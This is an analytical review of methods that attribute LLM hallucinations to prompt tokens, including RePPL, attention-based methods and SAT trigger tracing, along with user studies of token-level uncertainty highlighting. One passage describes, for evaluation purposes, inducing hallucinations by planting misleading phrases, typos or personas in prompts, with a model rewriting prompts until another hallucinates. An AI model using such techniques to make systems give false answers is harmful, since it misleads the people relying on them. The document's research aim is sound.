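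Deletion can also make a word look less important than it was. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that comprehensiveness was limited for every method it tested on biographies, because models can generate plausible text from memory. If a false sentence in the prompt repeats a mistake the model learned in training, deleting the sentence may not change the output.

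### Gentler ways to alter a prompt

Zhao and Aletras propose soft erasure, which deletes part of each token's vector instead of the whole token. To test comprehensiveness, they set each number in the vector to zero with a probability equal to the token's importance score, so a token with a score of 0.8 has about 80 per cent of its vector set to zero.

The researchers compared the hard and soft versions by checking how often each one rated a real attribution method above random scores. Soft erasure raised this share from 39 to 53 per cent for comprehensiveness, and from 35 to 46 per cent for sufficiency. These figures are low for measures meant to identify faithful explanations. Ties, which count as failures, may partly explain this. The real explanations may also have been no better than random in many cases, as Basu and Chakraborty later found with other models.

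Another option is to block attention to a token but leave it in the text, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does. The remaining tokens keep their positions, and the text doesn't have to be split into tokens again. However, each head's attention weights must still sum to 1, so blocking one word shifts attention to the others and changes RePPL's InnerPPL even if the answers stay the same. Counting wrong answers would be safer than recalculating InnerPPL.

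Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the lasting solution is to change how models are trained. They consider scores faithful only if the scores predict what happens when someone alters the input and training has prepared the model for that kind of alteration. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to reconstruct text with masked tokens, so masks that stand for missing words in a prompt match what it saw in training. The Llama and Qwen models in RePPL's experiments had no comparable training. Jacovi and Goldberg regard built-in interpretability as a claim that still needs checking, so they would require Steerling's explanations to pass the same tests as any others.

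Some attribution methods have limits that remain no matter how the input is altered. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* cites a proof that a class of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP (based on Shapley values), can do no better than guessing at some tasks. One of those tasks is identifying a misleading feature that a model relies on, which is close to what a developer does when looking for a trigger. The proof doesn't cover RePPL, but it shows that a method with a sensible formula still needs to be tested.

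### The dispute over attention

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions, a dispute that Jacovi and Goldberg summarise. Jain and Wallace looked for different attention maps that would leave the model's decision on a given input nearly unchanged. If very different maps can accompany the same decision, no single map can be the only explanation of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised this approach and trained whole models to imitate the original's decisions while attending to different words. They succeeded, which also counts against attention as an explanation, but they found that some attention maps carry useful information about a model's behaviour.

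Jacovi and Goldberg think searching for counterexamples is unproductive, because every explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some input. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task. The win rates in *ICE* are this kind of evidence. Under deletion, attention did better than random tokens in 24 of 28 settings, though sometimes only by a small margin.

This moderately supports using attention as a measure of importance, but RePPL's shading reflects variation in attention instead. Even if the average attention to a word measured its influence perfectly, variation in attention might not identify the words that cause errors.

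### What RePPL's masking test measures

Huang and colleagues tested the faithfulness of InnerPPL on a random fifth of their TriviaQA and SQuAD questions. They scored every input token, set the lowest 25, 50 or 75 per cent of scores to zero, and checked how well the remaining scores detected hallucinations. For comparison, they used the input tokens' logits, and attention pooled in each of the three ways, directly as importance scores. They count an explanation as more faithful if AUROC falls less, although they also consider the level of AUROC.

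| Score | TriviaQA: all scores | TriviaQA: top quarter | Change | SQuAD: all scores | SQuAD: top quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnerPPL | 0.797 | 0.786 | −0.011 | 0.742 | 0.732 | −0.010 |
| Logits | 0.669 | 0.637 | −0.032 | 0.512 | 0.502 | −0.010 |
| AvgPool | 0.600 | 0.576 | −0.024 | 0.513 | 0.530 | +0.017 |
| MaxPool | 0.626 | 0.624 | −0.002 | 0.502 | 0.545 | +0.043 |
| RollPool | 0.554 | 0.550 | −0.004 | 0.480 | 0.505 | +0.025 |

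InnerPPL detects hallucinations far better than the other scores at every level of masking, but masking reduces its performance more than that of MaxPool and RollPool on TriviaQA. On SQuAD, InnerPPL and the logits fall by the same amount, while all three pooled scores improve. Huang and colleagues describe the alternatives as showing "erratic drops", which doesn't fit the SQuAD results. The size of the fall is also a poor criterion for weak scores, because a score whose performance starts near 0.5 can fall very little.

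The more serious problem is that this test never changes the prompt. The researchers discard some of the scores only after the model has read the full question, given its answers and produced its attention maps. The test can therefore show which scores a detector needs, but not what the model would have answered without the highlighted words.

The result shows that InnerPPL detects errors nearly as well when it uses only the highest quarter of the token scores, which belong to the darkest words. But the other three quarters may contain much of the same signal. Suppose the token scores for a hallucinated answer are 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20, and those for a correct answer are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. The hallucinated answer has the higher score at every position, so in this example the choice of tokens makes no difference to detection.

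Scores could easily rise together like this, since differences in answer length raise the variation of every input token. Huang and colleagues didn't include a control that kept a random quarter of the scores, which would show how much the choice of tokens matters. If AUROC stayed near 0.78 on TriviaQA with random tokens, the test would provide no evidence that the darkest words matter more than the others.

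### Variation that begins after the first choice

InnerPPL's formula gives another reason to doubt that it measures causes directly. When the model predicts the first answer token, all ten samples have the same preceding text and therefore the same attention weights. All the variation that InnerPPL measures comes from later steps.

In short answers, that token often determines whether the answer is right. When a model starts to write "Clovis" as the first Carolingian king, it has already made the error. InnerPPL then compares how the model uses the question while finishing "Clovis" with how it does so while finishing some other name. The differences result at least partly from the model having chosen different answers.

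The highlights might still mark a phrase that triggered the hallucination. For example, a model may attend strongly to "Lion King" after writing "Elton" but hardly at all after writing "Elvis". Attention to "Lion King" would then vary a lot between samples, giving the phrase a dark shade, and it would also be the phrase that made the error more likely. But attention to a word can also vary because the samples are phrased differently, and the attention maps alone can't distinguish these cases.

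### Why uncertain words look unimportant

Huang and colleagues also compared each token's uncertainty with its importance, meaning the attention it receives. They found a negative correlation, so more uncertain tokens tended to be less important. They interpret this as a sign that uncertainty brings "chaos" to the correct attention pattern.

The formula could produce much of this correlation by itself. A token's uncertainty depends on the standard deviation of its attention divided by the mean, and the mean is its importance. A token with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005 has a ratio of 0.5. Another with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a ratio of only 0.1, although its standard deviation is four times as large. Unless the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, tokens that receive little attention will look more uncertain.

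The correlation was especially strong when the researchers masked 75 per cent of the scores, and the masking may have contributed to that. They excluded any token whose two scores had both been set to zero, which suggests that they masked importance and uncertainty separately. Suppose a prompt has 16 tokens and the two lists of scores are unrelated. Masking three quarters of each list leaves four scores in each. On average, one token keeps both scores, three keep only their importance, three keep only their uncertainty, and nine keep neither. Removing those nine leaves seven tokens, six of which have a score in one list and a zero in the other. If we record only whether each score is present, the correlation is −0.75, even though the original scores were unrelated.

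Neither effect obviously explains why the negative correlation was weaker for hallucinated answers than for correct ones when the prompt included a passage, but stronger when it didn't. This may reflect a real difference between errors about the context and errors about the world. Huang and colleagues call these findings preliminary and say that larger studies are needed. A good first step would be to subtract the correlation that random variation would produce through the formula.

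A dark word in a heatmap may therefore be one the model barely used, in which case changing it would probably have little effect on the answer. The heatmap could reduce this problem by also showing the average attention, or by hiding words below a minimum level of attention.

### Could the signal come from the instructions?

Some of the darkest tokens may not belong to the question, because InnerPPL also covers the text repeated in every prompt. If a trivia question has 14 words, the 18-word instruction and the roughly ten words of dates that Llama's template can add make up two thirds of the prompt.

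Masking 75 per cent of the scores would leave about ten of these 42 words. All ten could come from the fixed text, in which case RePPL would pass its masking test without using any words from the question. This is an extreme case, but Huang and colleagues don't report how the scores are divided between the instruction and the question.

The fixed text in the prompts could well help with detection. For example, attention to the words "Avoid full sentences" may change when one sample is a name and another is a sentence, and this change may indicate that the model is unsure. But words that appear in every prompt can't by themselves explain why the model got one question wrong and the next one right. Calculating AUROC once with only the question's tokens and once with only the fixed tokens would show how much each contributes. Fixed text makes up a smaller share of SQuAD prompts because each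 one includes a passage.

### Tracing an error across many prompts

Sun and colleagues change the prompt and run the model again. Their method, Subsequence Association Trace (SAT), searches for combinations of tokens that reproduce an error across prompts. The tokens must keep their order but don't have to be next to each other. In the example about the singer from New York, "Lion", "King" and "El" could be the trigger that makes the model continue with "ton John" instead of the correct "vis Crespo".

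The strength of the link between an input subsequence $\tilde s$ and an output subsequence $\tilde o$ is

$$\Psi(\tilde o,\tilde s)=\ln\frac{P(\tilde o\text{ in the output}\mid\tilde s\text{ in the input})}{P(\tilde o\text{ in the output})}$$

where both probabilities cover a wide range of inputs. Suppose "Elton John" appears in 2 per cent of all outputs, but in 20 per cent of those whose input contains "Lion", "King" and "El". Then $\Psi$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. A value of 0 would mean that the three tokens make no difference.

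Nobody can run a model on every possible input, so SAT approximates this range by altering the original prompt. The search works as follows:

1. Create 512 versions of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, such as "born" with "died" or "Raymond" with "Robert".
2. Run the model on each version and record whether the error appears.
3. Calculate $\Psi$ for every single token and keep the 20 best.
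4. Extend each of these with one more token from the prompt, and again keep the 20 best combinations.
5. Repeat until the combinations reach the maximum length.

Keeping only 20 combinations is necessary because a 20-token prompt has more than a million possible subsequences. The search can miss the best one if none of its parts stands out early.

Sun and colleagues tested each subsequence by building new prompts around it. They inserted gaps between the tokens and filled them in four ways: with random tokens, with words chosen by the language model BERT, and with two kinds of text written by ChatGPT models. The score is the percentage of new prompts whose output contained the same wrong text. The table compares SAT with attention and gradient SHAP when each method could keep half of the original tokens.

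| Task | Llama 70B: attention | Llama 70B: gradient SHAP | Llama 70B: SAT | Olmo 7B: attention | Olmo 7B: gradient SHAP | Olmo 7B: SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing code packages | 34.0 | 32.8 | 47.5 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 39.7 |
| Biographies | 0.7 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| Questions with false premises | 5.0 | 2.0 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 57.6 |
| Prime numbers | 39.3 | 21.3 | 70.4 | 19.1 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
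| US senators | 1.1 | 4.1 | 42.9 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 30.1 |
| Counting questions | 58.4 | 54.4 | 86.8 | 50.9 | 64.1 | 75.5 |
| Academic references | 0.1 | 14.7 | 30.1 | 27.4 | 26.9 | 48.4 |
| Average | 19.8 | 19.2 | 46.5 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 42.5 |

SAT did best on every task with both models. It also beat LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of removing tokens and averaged 15.9 for Llama and 19.1 for Olmo. The tokens that attention ranked highest almost never reproduced an error in a biography. These results don't include RePPL, and variation in attention might find triggers better than attention itself does. But they are a reason not to assume that a method based on attention will find triggers.

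Highlighted tokens can trigger the same hallucination in a different context. In one example, a model wrongly said that 10463, a prime number, equals 103 × 101. SAT picked out the tokens "104", "63" and "prime". When the researchers put these tokens into a story in which "the enigmatic figure, 10463" was the "prime defendant" in a trial, the model gave the same false factorisation.

Sun and colleagues also compared Olmo's errors with its public training data. Subsequences that were followed by the wrong text more often in the training documents also tended to reproduce the error more often, with a correlation of 0.72. This evidence supports the idea that the triggers reflect associations the model learned, and it doesn't depend on comparing SAT with other methods.

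### How far the tracing results go

The comparison favours SAT because its search maximises almost the same quantity that the test measures. Attention and gradient methods are designed to explain one output for one prompt, so we would expect them to be worse at predicting what happens in other prompts. The researchers also chose the 100 prompts for each task with the most frequently repeated hallucinations. Errors that appear only once in ten samples may have no trigger that a search could find.

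Like RePPL's masking test, this one does not compare the highlighted tokens with random ones. A random half of the prompt might also score well on the counting questions, where even LIME scored above 50 per cent.

The test also counts a hallucination as reproduced when the same text is correct in its new context. Asked which planets have a name containing the letter "l", Llama wrongly included Neptune, and SAT traced this to "planets", "contains" and "letter". Given one of the new prompts, the model listed planets, including Neptune, and this counted as reproducing the error. In another case, Olmo had given the target text, "Anno Domini", as part of a dubious reference. The new prompts led it to explain, correctly, that AD stands for Anno Domini. Some of the reproduced "hallucinations" are therefore ordinary associations between a topic and its vocabulary.

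SAT's evidence is still closer to a causal test than RePPL's, because the researchers changed the input and observed the output. It shows that a group of tokens can lead to the same text in different contexts, but not that the model would have answered the original question correctly without those tokens, because the test never removes them from the original prompt. The researchers also didn't replace any tokens in the system instruction, so SAT can't identify a trigger there.

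The theory behind SAT suggests another difficulty for uncertainty-based explanations. Sun and colleagues distinguish errors in which a wrong association is much stronger than the right one from errors in which the two are about equal. A dominant wrong association makes the model overconfident, so its samples will mostly agree and RePPL will have little variation to highlight, even though there is a clear trigger. When neither association is strong, the samples will vary and the highlights will be dark, but the prompt may contain no trigger at all. RePPL would therefore be best at finding triggers in cases between these extremes, such as when a misleading sentence raises the probability of a wrong answer from 10 to 50 per cent.

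SAT is also much slower because it needs 512 altered prompts for each error, compared with ten samples for RePPL. The user has to say which part of the output is wrong, too. These requirements could be acceptable for a developer investigating a recurring failure, but not for a chatbot that has to explain a flag within seconds.

### From highlighted words to repairs

If highlights mark real causes, they should help someone fix the answer. In a small demonstration, Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence" in the Cassini prompt, and the confused remarks disappeared. Madsen and colleagues describe a similar process for Steerling-8B, in which a developer traces an output to concepts inside the model and then strengthens or suppresses one of them. Neither method starts from uncertainty scores, and Huang and colleagues do not report trying to repair a prompt with RePPL.

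A system could also use the flagged words as search terms. If "Marta Ellingsen" were the most darkly highlighted phrase in a question, the system could look up that name instead of the whole question. This might save time even if the highlighted words did not strictly cause the hallucination, because the search only has to find the missing fact. It would have to be compared with searching for the full question, which is already fast.

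A repair can appear to work when it doesn't. For example, deleting the highlighted words may remove a hallucination only because the model then declines to answer. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) reviewed 116 works on correcting hallucinations without retraining and on related topics, and concluded that researchers should separately measure factual correctness, agreement with the source, informativeness and the share of questions answered.

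*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses a stricter design to study individual neurons associated with invented references. The researchers multiply a neuron's activation by a factor $\beta$ (0 switches the neuron off, and values above 1 amplify it), then have the model write its citations again. If the neuron causes errors, switching it off should reduce them and amplifying it should increase them. Testing both directions helps rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect.

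### A test that would settle the matter

The same two-way design would work for words. The main obstacle is that nobody knows the true trigger of an ordinary hallucination, but researchers can plant one:

1. Choose questions that a model answers correctly in at least 18 of 20 samples.
2. Add a misleading phrase to each question, and keep the cases in which at least half of the new samples give the same wrong answer.
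3. Let RePPL, average attention and SAT each highlight five tokens, ignoring the fixed instructions. Also pick five tokens at random and the five with the lowest RePPL scores.
4. Replace each set of five in at least two different ways, sample new answers, and count how many are correct.
5. Insert each set into other questions that the model answers correctly, and count how often the planted error appears.

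Existing work contains many phrases that could be planted in prompts. *HACK* (2025) induces hallucinations with deliberate typing errors and by telling the model to adopt a persona. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) has a model rewrite prompts until another model hallucinates. Many of its rewrites would be unsuitable because they remove helpful context or a request to check the facts, which leaves no word to highlight. Others change what the question means, so the original answer may no longer be correct.

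This test also needs the comparison with random tokens. If a prompt has 50 tokens and eight of them belong to the planted phrase, five random tokens will include at least one from the phrase about 60 per cent of the time, so a method that hits the phrase in 65 per cent of prompts would barely beat chance. The comparison with average attention shows whether measuring variation over ten samples adds anything to a single attention map.

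The results should be reported separately by how many samples repeat the wrong answer. RePPL can't highlight anything when all ten samples are identical, so a single average would depend mainly on how many confident errors the test contained. Suppose that, among the less confident errors, replacing the tokens RePPL highlights restores the correct answer in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for random tokens and 35 per cent for tokens chosen by average attention. A developer would then have good reason to start debugging with the words RePPL shades darkest. If all three figures were close to 25 per cent, RePPL could still be a good detector, but its shading of the question would accompany the error without identifying its cause.

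## Do token-level uncertainty displays help people judge answers?

Even highlights that mark the real cause of an error are useful only if people make better decisions with them.

### Appropriate reliance

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behaviour of following a system's advice. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

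Suppose a share $q$ of a model's answers is right, and a person accepts a share $a_R$ of the right answers and a share $a_W$ of the wrong ones. The share of correct decisions is then

$$q\,a_R+(1-q)(1-a_W)$$

If half the answers are right, a person who accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones judges 65 per cent of the answers correctly. A display that raises both acceptance rates by 10 points leaves accuracy at 65 per cent, so in this case a display helps only if it widens the gap between the two rates.

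Trust ratings alone can't show whether people judge answers correctly. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of answers based on retrieved documents, found that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants rated a model as more trustworthy with any of six displays of factuality scores than with none. People who had thought the answer inaccurate trusted it more after seeing the scores, while people who had thought it accurate trusted it less. Some of these shifts may be regression to the mean, and neither shows whether anyone made a better decision. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) randomly varied uncertainty highlighting in a large experiment, but it also measured trust by asking people how much they agreed with statements about it.

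### Four displays for the same medical answers

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports the most direct test of token highlighting. The 192 participants were US residents, nearly all with a university degree and none working in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

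The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. All of them read the same answers, but with different information about uncertainty:

- none
- one score for the whole answer, shown as a bar
- a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it, shown as a diagram
- a red background behind each word, darker for less probable words

The word display used raw probabilities, which reflect other things besides doubt about facts. Participants could point at a word to see its exact value, or hide the colour on words below a threshold.

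The table shows how often participants agreed with the AI and how often their own answers were correct, in per cent.

| Display | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Agreed overall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 51.7 | 67.4 | 65.7 |
| Whole answer | 76.6 | 55.1 | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0 | 51.9 | 66.9 | 64.6 |
| Words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 64.8 |

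Only word highlighting significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI overall. It raised the odds of agreement by a factor of 1.62 in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and questions. Agreement rose by about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. (A separate table in the paper gives slightly different splits, in which agreement with wrong answers rose from 47 to 58 per cent.) None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

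The balance would differ for a model that is usually right. If 90 per cent of the answers were right and people behaved as they did here, the formula above would give 79 per cent correct decisions without highlights and 84 per cent with them. But the improvement would come from accepting more answers, both right and wrong, and someone who accepted every answer without reading it would make 90 per cent correct decisions.

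Participants who saw the diagram of reasoning steps opened links for 32 per cent of the questions and searched the web for 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent in the group without a display. They were also less confident in their own answers, by 0.40 standard deviations. The score for the whole answer lowered confidence by 0.23 standard deviations, while word highlighting had no significant effect on it.

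Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the word display offers "local reassurance", and that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. The word display may reassure readers because they take the many pale words as confirmed. Some participants said the colours guided their attention, while others called them "visual noise".

As for accuracy, the researchers point out that the model's uncertainty estimates are often overconfident and that the questions were hard. One participant who reported checking carefully on the web got only half of them right.

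The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. The word display used token probabilities, while the other two used confidence figures that the model generated as text, and each display had its own visual design. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail normally comes with its own method. But no group saw randomly coloured words, so the colouring itself could have raised agreement.

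The agreement result also needs to be replicated. The paper compares three displays with the baseline on ten measures, and about one or two of those 30 comparisons would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all six of the significant differences the paper reports, but it could explain any one of them.

### Highlights for programmers

An earlier experiment suggests that it matters a lot which words are highlighted. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers at a technology company to correct code written by Codex, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three tasks. One task had no highlights, one had highlights on improbable tokens, and one had highlights on tokens a programmer would probably edit.

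To find the likely edits, the researchers had six other programmers correct each piece of code, and highlighted every token that at least four had changed. They adjusted the probability threshold so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of code, roughly 200 characters over the three tasks.

| Average result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
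| Tests passed by the code | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers worked significantly faster when the code highlighted tokens they were likely to edit than when it highlighted improbable tokens, but the advantage of edit highlights over no highlights was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting improbable tokens didn't significantly improve on no highlights in any measure.

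In one task, code meant to convert a number to base 7 added an extra "0" to every result. The likely-edit method highlighted only that "0". The probability method highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the model could have continued in several ways.

Programmers largely ignored the probability highlights. They left 74 per cent of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 77 per cent of the same tokens when they had no colour. Highlighting tokens that were likely to be edited had a larger effect, reducing the share left unchanged from 54 to 35 per cent, but participants gave even these highlights only a neutral rating for usefulness. One participant complained, "I do not know if I need to delete it".

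These results are close to a best case for predicting edits, because the predictions came from people who had corrected the same code. A general tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet.

Good highlights can also lead people to stop looking for errors too early. In the base 7 task, deleting the "0" was enough to pass the tests but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine programmers with likely-edit highlights made this mistake, a rate similar to the other groups'. These three submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those who made the mistake without highlights and 9.1 minutes for those who made it with probability highlights. This is only a hint of overreliance because the numbers of people are so small.

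### Highlighting or hiding doubtful text

Do and Geyer tested the effect of accurate highlights. They used ChatGPT biographies in which people had already labelled each fact as correct or incorrect, and 43 per cent were incorrect. Each of the 148 participants, all employees of the researchers' company, read four biographies in one of five versions. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

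| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Correct facts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Participants judged statements significantly better when the researchers removed the wrong facts or made them vague than when the researchers highlighted them. Participants also scored lower with highlights than with the unchanged biography, but not significantly. The highlights brought no improvement even though people had labeled the facts, so inaccurate detection can't be the only reason that highlights fail to help.

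One possible reason is that readers who saw highlighted errors opened Wikipedia less often, as the table shows. But this difference was not significant either, and the experiment wasn't designed to explain it.

Hiding text depends more on accurate labels than highlighting does, because a reader can overrule a mistaken highlight but can't recover a fact that has been hidden. A real detector would hide correct facts as well as errors. On HalluEntity, even Focus, the best of the five scores, flagged more correct entities than wrong ones. Do and Geyer's vague versions were also corrected by hand, which wouldn't happen in an automatic system.

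*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more correct ones. Villavicencio and colleagues found the reverse, but the highlights had the same weakness in both studies. They changed people's general willingness to accept answers more than their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

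### Adding reasons and advice

A system can add instructions if coloured words leave people unsure what to do. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that marks doubtful words, sentences, passages and relations between statements. The interface ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used U-Lens in a realistic task. They had to prepare a long answer from Qwen3-8B for a teammate, but could make only five checks, such as opening Wikipedia or asking another model. They did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler interface that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both interfaces used the same trained classifier to estimate whether a word, sentence or passage was correct.

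Participants finished in an average of 22.3 minutes with U-Lens and 28.8 minutes with the sentence labels. On average, they used 0.13 of their five checks on error-free text with U-Lens, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also found the work less mentally demanding with U-Lens, rating it 3.9 instead of 5.6 on a seven-point scale. They judged the text they checked correctly 72.5 per cent of the time with U-Lens and 62.5 per cent with the labels, but this difference was not significant.

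U-Lens therefore helped people decide where to look, but the evidence that it helped them decide what was true is weaker. The experiment can't show which part of the interface was responsible, or whether people do better with U-Lens than without any marks. Some participants also worried about what it left unmarked. One said that if a sentence had no mark, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

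Warren and colleagues tested explanations of uncertainty more directly in a fact-checking experiment. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two pieces of evidence that they could open. One group also received CLUE's written explanations of why the model was uncertain, a second received ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third received no explanation.

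For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong.

| Result | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Helpfulness of the explanation (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

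Participants rated the uncertainty explanations half a standard deviation more helpful than the number alone. But they rated explanations of the verdict just as highly, so the result isn't evidence for explaining uncertainty in particular. In every group, participants used right verdicts more than wrong ones by 37 to 39 points, so neither kind of explanation made them noticeably better at telling the two apart.

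The researchers had corrected some of the explanations by hand, which made this a favourable test. Even so, one participant described some of the uncertainty explanations as "very contradictory and confused". People who had access to the evidence may also have had little need for an explanation.

The certainty figure had a clearer effect on behaviour. Participants used 63 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty and 47 per cent of those with low certainty. The researchers had balanced certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so the figure did not indicate which verdicts were right. Its effect on participants despite this is a reason to check that a score tracks real errors before displaying it.

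### Why the results differ

The two experiments that highlighted raw token probabilities, one with medical answers and one with code, found no reliable improvement in people's performance. Highlights were more successful when they were based on data about mistakes or corrections, such as other programmers' edits or the labelled examples used for U-Lens. These results are consistent with the fact that token probabilities tend to flag correct words.

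Better highlights weren't enough in Do and Geyer's experiment, though, perhaps because of the task. Participants had to judge one statement and could look it up, so a highlight saved them little work. The programmers had only ten minutes, and the users of U-Lens had only five checks for a long text. Highlights probably help most when people can't examine everything and can tell when they have found an error. A programmer can run the code to find out whether a change worked, but someone with a hard medical question may search the web and still not know which answer is right.

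This may also explain why probability highlights raised agreement among readers of medical answers but hardly affected programmers. The programmers could test the code and soon learned to ignore misleading colours, while the readers had no comparable feedback.

The results also depend on who takes part. Villavicencio and colleagues found that many people checked answers even without a display, because they already knew that chatbots make mistakes. Their participants were well educated, and a less sceptical group might benefit more from a warning. The 18 U-Lens participants were young regular users of language models, and a group that small is not enough to rule out either a large improvement in accuracy or no improvement.

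The largest apparent benefits are in people's opinions of the displays. Participants rated U-Lens at 5.7 out of 7 for helping them manage uncertainty, compared with 3.1 for the sentence labels, although their judgements were not significantly more accurate. In the fact-checking experiment, participants also gave higher ratings without making better decisions. Opinions matter because people won't use a tool they find tiring, but they don't show whether people rely on the tool appropriately.

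In *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 US adults saw an example of a chatbot answer with a confidence label, a percentage, sources or no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment tested signals about whole answers, so it provides little evidence about token highlighting.

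In interviews for the same project, eight people disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Token highlighting could cause similar confusion, because readers might take a word's colour as the chance that the word is false. With RePPL, readers would need to learn two meanings for one colour scale, because the shading shows probability in the answer and varying attention in the question.

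### Question highlights and developers

No published study appears to have tested whether RePPL's shading of the question helps anyone. The CLUE explanations in the fact-checking experiment have the most similar purpose, but they are written in sentences, and people may respond differently to a heatmap.

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to highlight facts in the question and link its answer to them. Under time pressure, people who saw these highlights recognised correct answers more quickly and accurately. But when the model was wrong, the highlights tended to convince them that it was right.

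HoT marks facts that are supposed to support the answer, whereas RePPL marks words that the model used unevenly, so a dark word in RePPL might make people more cautious. The greater danger is that RePPL leaves the question unmarked when the model consistently repeats an error, which a reader could take as confirmation.

Developers are a separate audience. The programmers in the Codex experiment corrected a model's output, but none of them had to find the part of a prompt that caused a model's error. That is the main use for input highlights, and it takes different skills. Developers can also change a prompt and run it again, and so get the kind of feedback that readers of medical answers lacked.

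Prompts with planted misleading phrases would show whether highlights mark causes, and they could also be used in an experiment with developers. Each developer would repair the prompts without changing the question, using RePPL's highlights, random highlights or none. The researchers would compare how well the repaired prompts worked and how long each repair took. If developers did no better with RePPL's highlights than with random ones, the colours would be a distraction, even if people said they were helpful.
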